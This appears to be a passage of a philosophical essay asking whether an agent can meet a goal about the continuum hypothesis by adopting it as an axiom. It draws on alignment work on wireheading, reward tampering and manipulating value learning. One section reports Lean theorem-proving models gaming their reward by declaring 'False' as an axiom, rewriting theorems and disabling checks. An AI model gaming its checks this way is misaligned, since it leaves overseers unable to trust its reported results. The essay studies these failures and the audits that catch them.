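Adopting a new axiom does not change any observations. But an agent that scores itself by whether its own theory proves CH is in much the same position as the reward maximiser, because it can change the theory that determines its score.

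### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate its score from the state of the model. In his main example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite its two observations with values of its choice.

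If the agent gives probability p to "yes", its best guess has an expected score of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The three variables follow a fixed pattern, apart from a random error on about one step in a hundred. The agent can notice these errors by watching the two visible variables, and so stay nearly certain of the third. If it overwrites its observations, its estimate becomes less reliable with every step. Hibbard proves that the agent will therefore not overwrite them.

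This task resembles the wire example, where the agent must also match its action to a fact it cannot see. Hibbard's agent keeps observing because the hidden variable keeps changing and the visible ones give information about it. Neither is true of CH, which is fixed and which no sensor can detect. Hibbard also notes that once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic environment, it gains nothing from further observation. So the incentive that protects his agent from delusion would not protect an agent whose only interest was CH. As in his proposal, though, the score would still depend on the fact itself, as the agent models it, and a report about the fact would have no value of its own.

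Another difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must describe what to look for, such as "the variable that is not observed". Hibbard points out that the description might match no variable, or more than one. Similarly, a goal about "the universe of sets" could match nothing if formalists are right, or more than one universe if the multiverse view is right. When nothing matches, Hibbard's agent either fails or goes on searching.

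### Judging the new axiom by the present goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) considers agents that can rewrite themselves. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to give every outcome the maximum value.

Whether the agent changes its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. They call an agent hedonistic if it values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, and they prove that its best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the maximum value. A realistic agent predicts how the change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. It foresees that it would stop caring about chess and win fewer games, so it does not submit the command.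 An "ignorant" agent also judges by its present utility function but does not realise that rewriting itself will change what it does, so it is indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident.

Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to also chooses optimally, by the standard of the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. Suppose a new policy would make a worse choice than the old one after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so switching would lower its expected score, and an optimal agent would not switch. Repeating this argument at each step gives the theorem. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

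The theorem is about changes to policies and utility functions. A new axiom affects the agent's wire only by changing what the agent does, so we can treat adopting one as a change of policy. In this model the utility function depends only on what the agent does and observes. CH is neither an action nor an observation, so it has to enter through the agent's present credence in it. Suppose this credence is 0.6.

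| What the agent does | Expected score by its present beliefs | Expected score by its later beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts nothing and makes 1,000 paperclips | 600 | 600 |
| Adopts CH and makes 1,000 paperclips | 600 | 1,000 |
| Adopts the negation of CH and makes 1,000 staples | 400 | 1,000 |

A realistic agent uses the middle column. It gains nothing by adopting CH and would lose 200 by adopting the negation. An agent that used the last column would be eager to adopt either CH or its negation and wouldn't care which, even though it now thinks CH is more probable. So an agent that wants to match its product to the truth about CH has no reason to adopt an axiom just to raise its score, if it evaluates the result by its current beliefs.

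Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function ignores the record of the agent's self-modifications. A current-system proof goal seems to violate this assumption, because its score depends on which axioms the agent has added. If so, their theorem is no argument against adoption. An agent with this goal can foresee the consequences perfectly, judge them by its present goal, and adopt CH at once.

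### Representation hacking

The chess player in the example changes what it wants. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, call this motivation hacking. They distinguish it from representation hacking, in which an agent keeps its goal but deliberately changes its picture of the world so that the goal seems better satisfied. In their example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies simulates some, which is easier than caring for real ones. They also describe representation drift, in which an agent's concepts shift as a side effect of learning. For instance, someone might decide that cows count as pets.

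If an agent adopts the continuum hypothesis as an axiom because it wants the hypothesis to be true, it is doing something closer to representation hacking than to motivation hacking. Its goal is the same as before, but it has altered the part of itself that it uses to judge whether it has succeeded.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how tidy it believes its surroundings to be. The robot could overwrite this belief in its memory, or it could replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as a sign of tidiness. Adopting a new axiom is more like replacing the routine, because it affects all the agent's later reasoning.

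Herd and colleagues think that judging every action by a fixed goal is not enough to prevent representation hacking, because the agent can change the representations to which the goal is applied. Holding the agent's credence at 0.6, as in the middle column of the table, avoids the problem. But an agent whose credence was always held fixed could never learn anything about CH.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a rule that permits learning but forbids this kind of tampering. The agent does not know which of several utility functions is right, and treats its rewards as evidence of which is right. In the wire example, which has a similar form, the right function counts paperclips with probability 0.6 and staples with probability 0.4.

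Without the rule, such an agent may arrange its evidence to favour whichever function is easier to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent thinks losing at chess is twice as likely to be bad as good. It can lose on purpose, set its reward sensor to the maximum, and conclude from the reward that losing was the aim. An agent with wire could do the same with axioms. Suppose it has enough wire to make 1,200 staples or 1,000 paperclips. By its present beliefs, paperclips are better, with an expected score of 600 against 480 for staples. But if it adopts the negation of CH and makes staples, it will believe it has scored 1,200.

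Everitt and Hutter let an agent take only actions that leave its expected belief about the right utility function unchanged. They compare this to checking the fridge for milk, where you should learn whether there is any by looking inside, not by deciding to look. Applied to CH, the rule allows an agent with credence 0.6 to read a new argument that is equally likely to raise its credence to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, because the average is still 0.6. The rule does not allow the agent to adopt CH, because that would certainly raise its credence to 1.

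The agent might try adopting CH with probability 0.6 and its negation with probability 0.4, which also gives an average of 0.6. But Everitt and Hutter require the average to stay the same within each state that an action could lead to, including the state in which the agent has just adopted CH. They prove that under their rule the agent values an outcome by averaging the possible utility functions, weighted by its original probabilities. For the wire, this gives 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of staples, as in the middle column of the table.

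### Is the agent cheating?

An agent with a current-system proof goal for CH can satisfy it by adopting CH as an axiom, because its theory then proves CH. The agent has no false beliefs and has not faked any measurements. If the person who wrote the goal was hoping for a discovery about sets, they specified the wrong goal.

Majha and colleagues use a separate term, specification gaming, for cases in which an agent exploits a flaw in the goal its designers wrote down. The classic example is a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles collecting a stray reward. The current-system proof goal fits specification gaming better than wireheading.

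Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function with a similar flaw. It scores the world by the output of the agent's reward sensor after any tampering, so an agent that pursues it faithfully will tamper with the sensor. Giving an agent goals about the state of the world instead of its observations does not always prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors and its list of axioms are both part of the world.

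Majha and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, by which an agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it acts differently from an agent that has no access to its own internal parts. Our agent is vulnerable by this test, since it could not adopt CH if its axioms were locked. But if a mathematician tells the agent to work in ZFC with CH from now on, obeying also requires an edit that an agent with locked axioms couldn't make, and nobody would accuse it of cheating. The same edit is a problem only when the person who gave the instruction wanted something that the edit does not provide.

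The goal of believing CH raises the same issue. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether we would enter a machine that gave us the most pleasant delusions but made us useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent that maximises its reward signal would enter, unlike one with a utility function over states of the world. Someone who only wants to believe CH should be happy to adopt it as an axiom, or to take a pill with the same effect. Cantor spent years trying to prove CH, and it is hard to imagine him accepting the pill in place of a proof.

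### Calling a tail a leg

In an old riddle often attributed to Abraham Lincoln, a dog still has four legs if we call its tail a leg, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one.

Conventionalists think that the rules of our language make mathematical sentences true. On their view, if an agent makes the continuum hypothesis (CH) one of its rules for the word "set", then "CH is true" becomes a true sentence of its new language. But they can still agree that this does not satisfy the goal if it changes what "set" means. The agent's instructions belong to the language in which someone gave them, and the agent has only made true a different sentence with the same spelling. Similarly, if English speakers began to use "leg" for tails as well, "dogs have five legs" would become true, but anyone who had asked for a five-legged dog in the old language would still not have one.

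The comparison is unfair in one respect, because "leg" already excluded tails. If the old use of "set" left CH open, adopting CH doesn't contradict that use. Adopting it may be more like deciding which woman is the mother when one provided the egg and another carried the child, Shapiro's example of sharpening a word. When a court decides such a case, we don't usually say it has changed the subject.

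Sharpening differs from an ordinary change of meaning because it preserves everything that was definitely true or false before, so an agent cannot use it to turn a clear failure into a success. But this doesn't show that sharpening achieves the goal, because adopting the negation of CH would preserve just as much. A man with a middling amount of hair who hopes that he isn't bald could stipulate that "bald" applies only to people with less hair than he has. This breaks no rule of English, but it gains him nothing if he cared about his hair. If he cared about what other people call him, they would have to accept his stipulation too.

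A court's ruling on who is the mother has an effect because the parties must accept it, and we expect the judge to have reasons other than personal convenience. An agent that makes 1,000 staples and then defines "set" more precisely so that CH is false has neither that authority nor such reasons.

If the person who gave the instruction would be content with either sharpening, the agent can legitimately adopt a new axiom, but it hardly needs to. If there is no fact about CH, the rule that Williams calls Caprice already permits the agent to make all paperclips or all staples, so the axiom would only help it remember its choice.

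The table shows whether adopting CH achieves each goal under four views of mathematics, assuming that ZFC is consistent, that there are facts about what is provable, and that the agent believes what its theory proves.

| What the agent wants | One universe of sets | Formalism | Conventionalism | Many universes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH is true | No | Only if "true" means provable in the agent's current theory | In the new language, but not in the old one | Only if the goal is about whichever universe the agent adopts |
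| ZFC proves CH | No | No | No | No |
| Some consistent extension of ZFC proves CH | Already achieved | Already achieved | Already achieved | Already achieved |
| The agent's current theory proves CH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent believes CH | Yes | Yes, if accepting a rule counts as belief | Yes | Yes |

The philosophy of mathematics matters mostly in the first row. If there is one universe of sets, adopting CH leaves its truth value unchanged unless the meaning of "set" changes, in which case the agent is no longer talking about what it was asked about. On the multiverse view, adopting CH restricts the agent's attention to universes where CH is true. This helps only if the person who gave the instruction left the choice of universe to the agent.

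### Theorem provers that add assumptions

AI systems that write formal proofs have already exploited added assumptions. Many write in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. During training, a proof earns a reward if the checker accepts it. But Lean also lets anyone declare new axioms and accepts proofs that use them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that when they trained such a system at the Chinese company Meituan, the share of accepted proofs jumped about 80 steps into reinforcement learning. They found that their software checked whether the proof compiled and whether the theorem's statement matched the original, but let the model edit everything else in the file. When they tested this model on 1,024 training problems, 97.9 per cent of its proofs compiled, but only 27.9 per cent passed a stricter check that compared the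 whole file with the original problem. They corrected the reward and resumed training from step 80. Only 69.8 per cent of the resulting model's proofs compiled, but 48.7 per cent passed the stricter check.

Their catalogue lists nine patterns of cheating, and only one involves declaring unproven assumptions as axioms. In their example, the new axiom is "False", from which everything follows. Another pattern introduces a contradictory premise as a global variable, which has much the same effect. Four patterns change what the theorem says. The model can replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, redefine powers so that they always equal 0, declare that every number divides every other, or change a constant in the problem from 2025 to 15. The remaining three interfere with the checking. The model can make Lean stop before it reaches the theorem, change how Lean interprets the code,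 or switch off a safeguard against circular arguments.

Declaring an axiom is sometimes legitimate. When the same system works on a long proof, it lists the lemmas it has already proved as axioms so that it does not have to keep their full proofs in memory.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) reports a case that is harder to spot. In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. It uses an axiom called sorryAx, from which any statement follows. Evaluators normally reject a proof if they find the placeholder in it, but the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes produced proofs that depended on sorryAx and still passed this check. These proofs relied on a flaw, already known to the model's developers, in a Lean command that searches for the next step of a proof.

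In August 2026, Bodla and Yang reported the results of using Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof. They gave the DeepSeek model 128 attempts at each problem in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. The audit reduced the number of problems counted as solved from 18 to 10 when the model wrote whole proofs independently, and from 44 to 25 when it used their search method. They found no proofs that failed the audit on their three other benchmarks, or from the other two models they tested.

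In both studies the researchers wanted proofs from Lean's usual axioms, which is a fixed-system proof goal. Their automatic checks came closer to measuring a current-system proof goal, because they accepted some proofs that relied on assumptions the model had added. Every statement follows from "False" or sorryAx, so a model that uses them resembles the agent that adopts 0 = 1 rather than the one that adopts CH. Competition problems also normally have ordinary proofs, so the models were avoiding work that someone could do, whereas an agent that adopts CH has no ordinary proof to look for.

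An audit like Bodla and Yang's would easily catch an agent that had proved CH by adopting it, because CH would appear in the list of axioms. It would not catch an agent that had redefined "set", because it does not check what the terms in a theorem mean. It also could not determine whether CH should be a permitted axiom, which someone has to decide before the audit begins.

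## When is adopting an axiom a discovery?

Mathematicians adopt axioms too. Ernst Zermelo included the axiom of choice in his 1908 axioms for set theory and had to defend it against many of his colleagues, and others added the replacement axiom in the 1920s. Many set theorists believe that these additions captured something true about sets. An agent that adopts the negation of CH because the stapling machine is nearer has learned nothing about sets, although formally it has done much the same thing. Bertrand Russell joked that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. The agent needs to know what work would justify adopting an axiom.

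### Reasons for accepting an axiom

Gödel recognised two kinds of reason for adopting an axiom. Intrinsic reasons come from the concept of set itself. For example, we form sets in stages, and it would be arbitrary for the stages to end at a point that the present axioms can describe. This is an argument for inaccessible cardinals. Extrinsic reasons come from an axiom's consequences. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, trace this idea to Russell, who wrote in 1907 that we believe the axioms because we can see that their consequences are true. On this view, axioms resemble laws of nature, which physicists accept because they fit observations.

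Large cardinals provide a good example. In 1970 Donald Martin assumed that a measurable cardinal exists and proved that in every infinite game of a certain kind, one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1975 he proved a large part of this result from ZFC alone. The second proof was like the confirmation of a prediction based on the large cardinal axiom.

Neither CH nor its negation adds any arithmetical theorems to those of ZFC. Both would therefore pass every such arithmetical test, so passing is not evidence for one over the other.

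Penelope Maddy has developed the extrinsic side in detail. In *Believing the Axioms* (1988) she collected the arguments that set theorists give. In *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997) she defended a maxim they often follow, which is to prefer axioms that allow as many mathematical structures as possible. The maxim counts against V = L, an axiom that implies CH. Accepting V = L rules out measurable cardinals, whereas someone who accepts a measurable cardinal can still study what V = L implies by working inside L. Most set theorists appear to reject V = L, according to *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025).

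Maddy argues in *Defending the Axioms* (2011) that extrinsic reasons for adopting an axiom are the basic ones. She also thinks that fruitfulness is not up to us, since a set theorist can want an axiom to lead to deep theorems and find that it doesn't. Adopting an axiom can therefore rest on a discovery about what follows from it. An agent whose goal requires CH to be true in a universe that exists independently of us still needs a further argument that fruitful axioms are true there.

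Ash and Clarke-Doane doubt the comparison with science because mathematicians who disagree about axioms often also disagree about the intuitions that are supposed to serve as data. Physicists who disagree about dark matter, by contrast, still mostly agree about the observations. The axiom of choice implies that of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other, which sounds right. It also implies that we can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size as the original. Some people conclude that the axiom is false, others that our intuitions about space are unreliable. The set theorist Ronald Jensen attributed such disagreements to "deeply rooted differences in mathematical taste".

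They also suspect that training shapes taste. Koellner has cited the wide acceptance of projective determinacy among set theorists who know the arguments for it. Ash and Clarke-Doane point out that he studied with Woodin, its most prominent advocate, and ask whether he would have the same intuitions if he had studied with Jensen. This is a fair worry, though it applies less to evidence like Martin's, which does not depend on taste. Physicists have teachers too, but experiments can prove those teachers wrong, and nobody has an experiment that could do this for CH.

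### What trusting a theory commits us to

In one case the agent seems to have almost no choice about adopting an axiom. If it trusts ZFC, it accepts whatever ZFC proves. It also knows that 0 is not 1, so it seems bound to accept that ZFC does not prove 0 = 1, which means that ZFC is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Feferman studied this step for decades. A reflection principle for a theory states, for each sentence A, that if the theory proves A, then A. When A is 0 = 1, this implies that the theory is consistent. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory like ZFC proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A, so such a theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own reflection principle. In *Reflecting on Incompleteness* (1991), Feferman asked what else we ought to accept once we accept certain concepts and principles, and he used reflection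 to answer.

The agent can then repeat the step, because the enlarged theory has its own reflection principle. Feferman proved in 1962 that if we continue far enough into the infinite, along a suitable route, we can prove every true statement of arithmetic. But the route depends on how we describe the infinite stages, and an agent could not identify a suitable description without already knowing much of what it hoped to learn.

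Some philosophers deny that trust brings this commitment. Walter Dean argued in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015) that people who hold certain positions have principled reasons to accept a theory without it. For example, a finitist, who accepts only reasoning about finite calculations, may accept every theorem of a weak arithmetic but not a general claim about all its proofs, because her reasons for the theorems do not extend to that claim. Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied in 2019 that everyone who accepts a theory takes on a minimal commitment, such as that its axioms are true, but that whether they are also committed to reflection depends on why they accept the theory.

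That seems right, though it depends on how the agent uses ZFC. An agent that only explores what follows from the axioms can stay neutral about their consistency, but one that would bet all its wire on any theorem can hardly also bet that the axioms are inconsistent. Adding the reflection principle to ZFC still leaves CH undecided, if the resulting theory is consistent, because forcing can make CH either true or false while preserving the principle.

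### Ultimate L and the case for CH

In *Gödel's Program in Set Theory*, Müller and Sargsyan (2024) describe Gödel's question of whether new axioms might decide natural statements such as the continuum hypothesis (CH). Large cardinal axioms alone do not decide CH, so Woodin concluded that they can help, if at all, only "in some unexpected way".

Woodin's own proposal is Ultimate L, the hypothetical L-like universe with all the large cardinals. An NSF grant abstract explains that V = L settles CH and leaves no room for forcing, but refutes most strong axioms of infinity. The axiom V = Ultimate L is meant to keep these advantages while remaining compatible with those axioms. It implies CH, but Woodin had argued around 2000 that CH was false, so he can't be accused of choosing the axiom to get the answer he already favored.

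The proposal depends on unproved conjectures about HOD, the class of hereditarily ordinal-definable sets. A set is ordinal-definable if some formula defines it using only ordinals as parameters, and it belongs to HOD if its members, their members, and so on are also ordinal-definable. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, the universe V is either very close to HOD or very far from it. If they are close, then for each singular cardinal above the extendible one, the next cardinal is the same in HOD as in V. (A singular cardinal is the limit of a shorter sequence of smaller cardinals.) Woodin's HOD Conjecture states that ZFC with an extendible cardinal proves that V and HOD are close.

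*Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2024) introduced two kinds of cardinal that threaten this picture. Certain large cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice are defined using truth-preserving maps from a whole level of the universe to itself. The new definitions require the maps to be defined on only part of the level. The resulting "exacting" cardinals, and the stronger "ultraexacting" ones, are each consistent with ZFC if a known axiom called I0 is. The existence of an exacting cardinal implies that V is not equal to HOD, so it contradicts V = Ultimate L, which implies that they are equal. If ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, both the HOD Conjecture and the Ultimate L Conjecture are false.

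No one knows whether it is consistent. Aguilera and colleagues derived it from large cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice, and set theorists do not agree that those cardinals are consistent. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025), Aguilera said he thought the consequences of the new cardinals were grand, but "We just don't know what they are yet."

The HOD Conjecture asserts that a certain proof exists, so if it is true, someone could find the proof and a computer could check it. If it is false, then a certain theory is consistent, and one can prove that consistency only by assuming something stronger.

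The conjecture was still open in late 2026. In September, Lücke and Poveda (2026) wrote in *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* that it was "widely open" whether one can construct, from assumptions compatible with ZFC, a universe that has such large cardinals and is far from its HOD. In November, Hamkins and Yao (2026) still treated Woodin's claim as a conjecture in *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy*. They also noted that an exacting cardinal *below* an extendible one can exist in a universe close to its HOD, if another strong axiom is consistent.

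Gabriel Goldberg has questioned how much the new cardinals show. He and Blue defined "cover exacting" cardinals, a stronger kind to which most of the arguments for exacting cardinals also apply. These are consistent with ZFC if I0 is, but Blue and Goldberg proved that none exists above an extendible cardinal. *On cover exacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) extends this result by replacing the extendible cardinal with a weaker kind. So two axioms can each look natural and be consistent without being consistent together. This weakens the argument that exacting and extendible cardinals should be able to coexist in the required order, though it does not show that they can't.

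If the HOD Conjecture turned out to be false, the agent would lose its best current argument for paperclips. CH might still be true, though, and the agent would not have gained an argument for staples.

### Forcing axioms and darts

The main rivals of Ultimate L are forcing axioms. Roughly, they state that if forcing could add an object that meets certain requirements, an object meeting them already exists. Martin's Maximum, which Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced in the 1980s, is the strongest axiom of a standard type. It covers ℵ₁ requirements at a time and implies that the continuum is ℵ₂. In the 1990s Woodin proposed another axiom, "star", which also implies that the continuum is ℵ₂. David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved in 2021 that a slightly strengthened version of Martin's Maximum implies star; before then, the two axioms had looked like competitors.

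An agent that accepted either axiom would make staples. The theorem is extrinsic evidence for both, since people had proposed them for different reasons and they turned out to fit together. But both express the idea that the universe should be rich in the sets that forcing can provide, so their agreement should be weaker evidence for someone who doesn't share that idea. Maddy's maxim doesn't obviously decide the question either, because defenders of Ultimate L claim that it also leaves room for as much as possible.

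Freiling's dart argument counts against CH on different grounds. Mumford and Friedman (2026), in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician*, strengthen it with relativity. They imagine two throwers so far apart that not even light could travel from either throw to the other, so neither dart could depend on where the other landed.

They also adopt a stronger axiom of Freiling's about an infinite sequence of darts. Suppose a function assigns a set of probability 0 to every infinite list of numbers. According to the axiom, there is a sequence of darts in which no dart lands in the set assigned to the list of all the others. This contradicts the axiom of choice. We group together all lists that become the same after we delete finitely many entries from each, and use the axiom of choice to pick one representative from each group. We then assign to each list the countable set of numbers in its group's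 representative. Removing one dart from the sequence does not change the group, so every dart has to miss the same countable set. But that set contains all but finitely many of the darts.

Mumford and Friedman therefore give up the axiom of choice for uncountable collections. The dart argument refutes the claim that we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors. That claim is equivalent to CH if we assume the axiom of choice, but otherwise there might be neither such an ordering nor a set of intermediate size. Both are missing in Solovay's model, which satisfies Mumford and Friedman's axioms, so an agent that gave up the axiom of choice because of the dart argument could still end up making paperclips.

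### A different history

Hamkins thinks that CH could easily have been one of the basic axioms. In his thought experiment, mathematicians develop a rigorous theory of infinitesimals early in the history of calculus. They treat the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, as the natural setting for the subject, and they want to know that there is only one such number system. The usual construction of the hyperreals involves an arbitrary choice. Every choice leads to the same structure if CH is true, but different choices can lead to different structures if it is false. These mathematicians would have adopted CH to guarantee that calculus had a single number system. Hamkins presented the argument again in September 2026, in a talk at the University of Notre Dame, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*.

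By extrinsic standards, this is a respectable reason for CH. We could accept CH for the same reason, but few people feel the need, because we learned calculus with the real numbers, which ZFC already proves unique. If there is a single universe of sets and CH is false in it, the mathematicians in Hamkins's story would be mistaken and might never find out. The story suggests that the agent should not put much weight on how set theorists currently feel about CH, though it does not show that there is no fact about whether CH is true.

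### Which axiom came first

Abram Demski raised a related problem in an online discussion with Scott Garrabrant. Suppose someone accepts new mathematics by a consistent standard, so that if they would accept an axiom, they would never have accepted its negation. The standard then fixes everything they could ever accept. By Tarski's theorem on truth, there is a more powerful mathematics that they could never accept. If they would instead accept either of two opposed axioms, depending on which they met first, a good teacher could lead them to more powerful mathematics, but a bad one could mislead them.

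The arguments about CH show how this might happen. An agent might accept any well-supported axiom that is compatible with what it has accepted so far. If it hears about Ultimate L first, it will accept CH and then reject Martin's Maximum. If it hears about Martin's Maximum first, it will accept that axiom and reject CH. A teacher who would gain staples from one of these outcomes could bring it about by choosing which axiom to present first.

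Demski also wondered whether an agent could be misled if it thinks that no part of the mathematical multiverse is more real than another. It might reply that its teacher had only introduced it to a different universe. But if the person who gave the instruction had a particular universe in mind, the agent could still make the wrong product.

### A test for the agent

A natural criterion is that the agent should adopt an axiom only if it would have done so whatever the axiom implied for its goal. We can test this in the wire example by reversing the instruction, so that CH calls for staples and its negation for paperclips, while keeping everything else the same, including the stapling machine. An agent that adopted the negation of CH to justify making staples will now adopt CH, while one that was following arguments about sets will adopt the same axiom as before.

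Demski's problem suggests a second test, in which we change the order in which the agent hears about the axioms.

| Why the agent adopts the axiom | If we reverse the instruction | If it hears of the rival first |
|---|---|---|
| It suits the nearer machine | Adopts the opposite | No change |
| It was the first compatible axiom it met | No change | Adopts the rival |
| A coin landed heads | No change | No change |
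| The agent trusts ZFC and infers that ZFC is consistent | No change | No change |

Choosing an axiom by coin flip passes both tests, so passing them is not enough to make adoption a discovery. The agent also needs a reason that bears on whether the axiom is true. If no such reason exists, the agent learns nothing by adopting the axiom, however impartial it is.

The first test also needs care when the goal is mathematical. A set theorist who wants interesting theorems may adopt an axiom because it leads to them, and would drop it if it didn't. She fails the test, but she does nothing wrong if she claims only that the axiom is useful. If she takes its usefulness as evidence of truth, as Gödel did, she should be able to explain why an axiom that leads to interesting theorems is more likely to be true.

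*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a similar fault in agents that learn what to value. In its example, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it ought to bake cakes and a 50% chance that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. It predicts that they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and kill three people, for an expected score of 1.5. It therefore prefers not to ask. An agent that adopts a convenient axiom is engaging in the same kind of manipulation, except that it creates a belief instead of avoiding one.

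Armstrong first considers a rule like Everitt and Hutter's, that no action may change what the agent expects to believe about its values. He finds that this is not enough. In the wire example, suppose one of the agent's two machines is broken, each with equal probability, and the agent always adopts whichever of CH and its negation suits the working machine. If its credence in CH was 0.5, its expected credence after adoption is still 0.5, because CH and its negation are equally likely to suit the working machine. The rule therefore allows this policy. Armstrong's stronger rule requires the expected probability to stay the same given any particular fact. It forbids the policy because, given that the paperclip machine works, the agent's credence in CH is certain to rise to 1, though a broken stapling machine is not evidence about sets.

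### The Partition Principle

AI systems can now help with the proofs in this work. According to the Partition Principle, dividing a set into non-overlapping parts never produces more parts than the set has members. The axiom of choice implies this principle because it lets us choose one member from each part. For over a century, nobody knew whether the principle also implies the axiom of choice. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it does not, with code for the proof checker Lean.

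Asaf Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution but declined to send it. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) calls the paper unclear and muddled, and objects that OpenAI published hundreds of results and left mathematicians to make sense of them. He complains that the proof does not help people understand the subject, a problem that checking it by computer does not fix.

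A proof settles only what follows from what. The Partition Principle sounds obvious, but it fails in Solovay's model, where grouping together real numbers that differ by a rational number gives more groups than there are real numbers. Some people, but not all, will find this harder to believe than that one ball can become two. A mathematician who accepts the Partition Principle but doubts the axiom of choice now knows that the principle does not commit her to the axiom, but she still needs a reason to accept the principle.

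## Can the goal keep its meaning when the agent's mathematics changes?

New mathematics can change an agent's view of what its axioms describe, as well as the axioms themselves. Suppose an agent believes in a single universe of sets when it receives the wire instruction, and later reads Hamkins and comes to believe in many. It has not changed its utility function, but it took "CH is true" to mean "true in the universe of sets", and it no longer believes there is a single universe.

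### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If its utility function assigns values to the states of one model and the agent then adopts another, the function may no longer apply to anything. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and has to work out what it was supposed to keep constant.

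An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its inputs, which stay the same kind of thing when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate a signal that only represents those changes. Caring only about inputs would also not help with CH, because no input carries information about it.

De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the new model back into the old one. A map φ sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the value of the new state is the average of the old utility function U over that distribution. He chooses φ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should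 get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the sum.

He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent at first thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

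### The wire in a new model

The method works for the corridor because the agent can see the ends. In the wire example, each state of the old model records what the agent has made and whether CH is true. Suppose the new model records only what the agent has made, because CH is true in some universes and false in others whatever happens. We can require the map from new states to old ones to preserve what the agent has made, so that it sends "1,000 paperclips" to "1,000 paperclips and CH true" with probability q and to "1,000 paperclips and CH false" with probability 1 − q.

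Every value of q predicts the paperclips and staples perfectly. The choice of q matters only when we use the new model to predict the old one, which included CH. The penalty is −log q for each old state where CH is true and −log(1 − q) for each one where it is false. There are equally many of both, so the total penalty is smallest when q is one half. This value comes from the symmetry between the two labels, not from any fact about sets. A thousand paperclips are then worth 500, as are a thousand staples and any mixture that uses all the wire. The agent therefore becomes indifferent between them, even if it was 90 per cent sure of CH before the crisis.

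Suppose instead that the new model does record a fact about CH, such as whether it is true in the core, the universe contained in all the others. The new model then has exactly the same structure as the old one, and two maps between them fit perfectly. One matches "true in the core" with "true", and the other matches "false in the core" with "true". De Blanc's criterion cannot choose between them because it requires the map to ignore how we label the states. An agent that picked the second map would make staples if CH were true in the core. Giving the agent a program that searches for proofs would not help it choose, because the same derivations exist whether CH is true or false.

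Requiring the agent to keep the name "CH" would rule out the reversed map, but several readings meet that requirement. Suppose universes where CH is true have a total weight of 0.4, CH is true in the core, and someone offers a guaranteed score of 100 in exchange for the wire.

| What "CH is true" becomes | 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 staples | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in every universe | 0 | 0 | Sell the wire |
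| True in a weighted share of universes | 400 | 600 | Make staples |
| True in the core | 1,000 | 0 | Make paperclips |

(In each row, the agent reads "CH is false" in the same way.)

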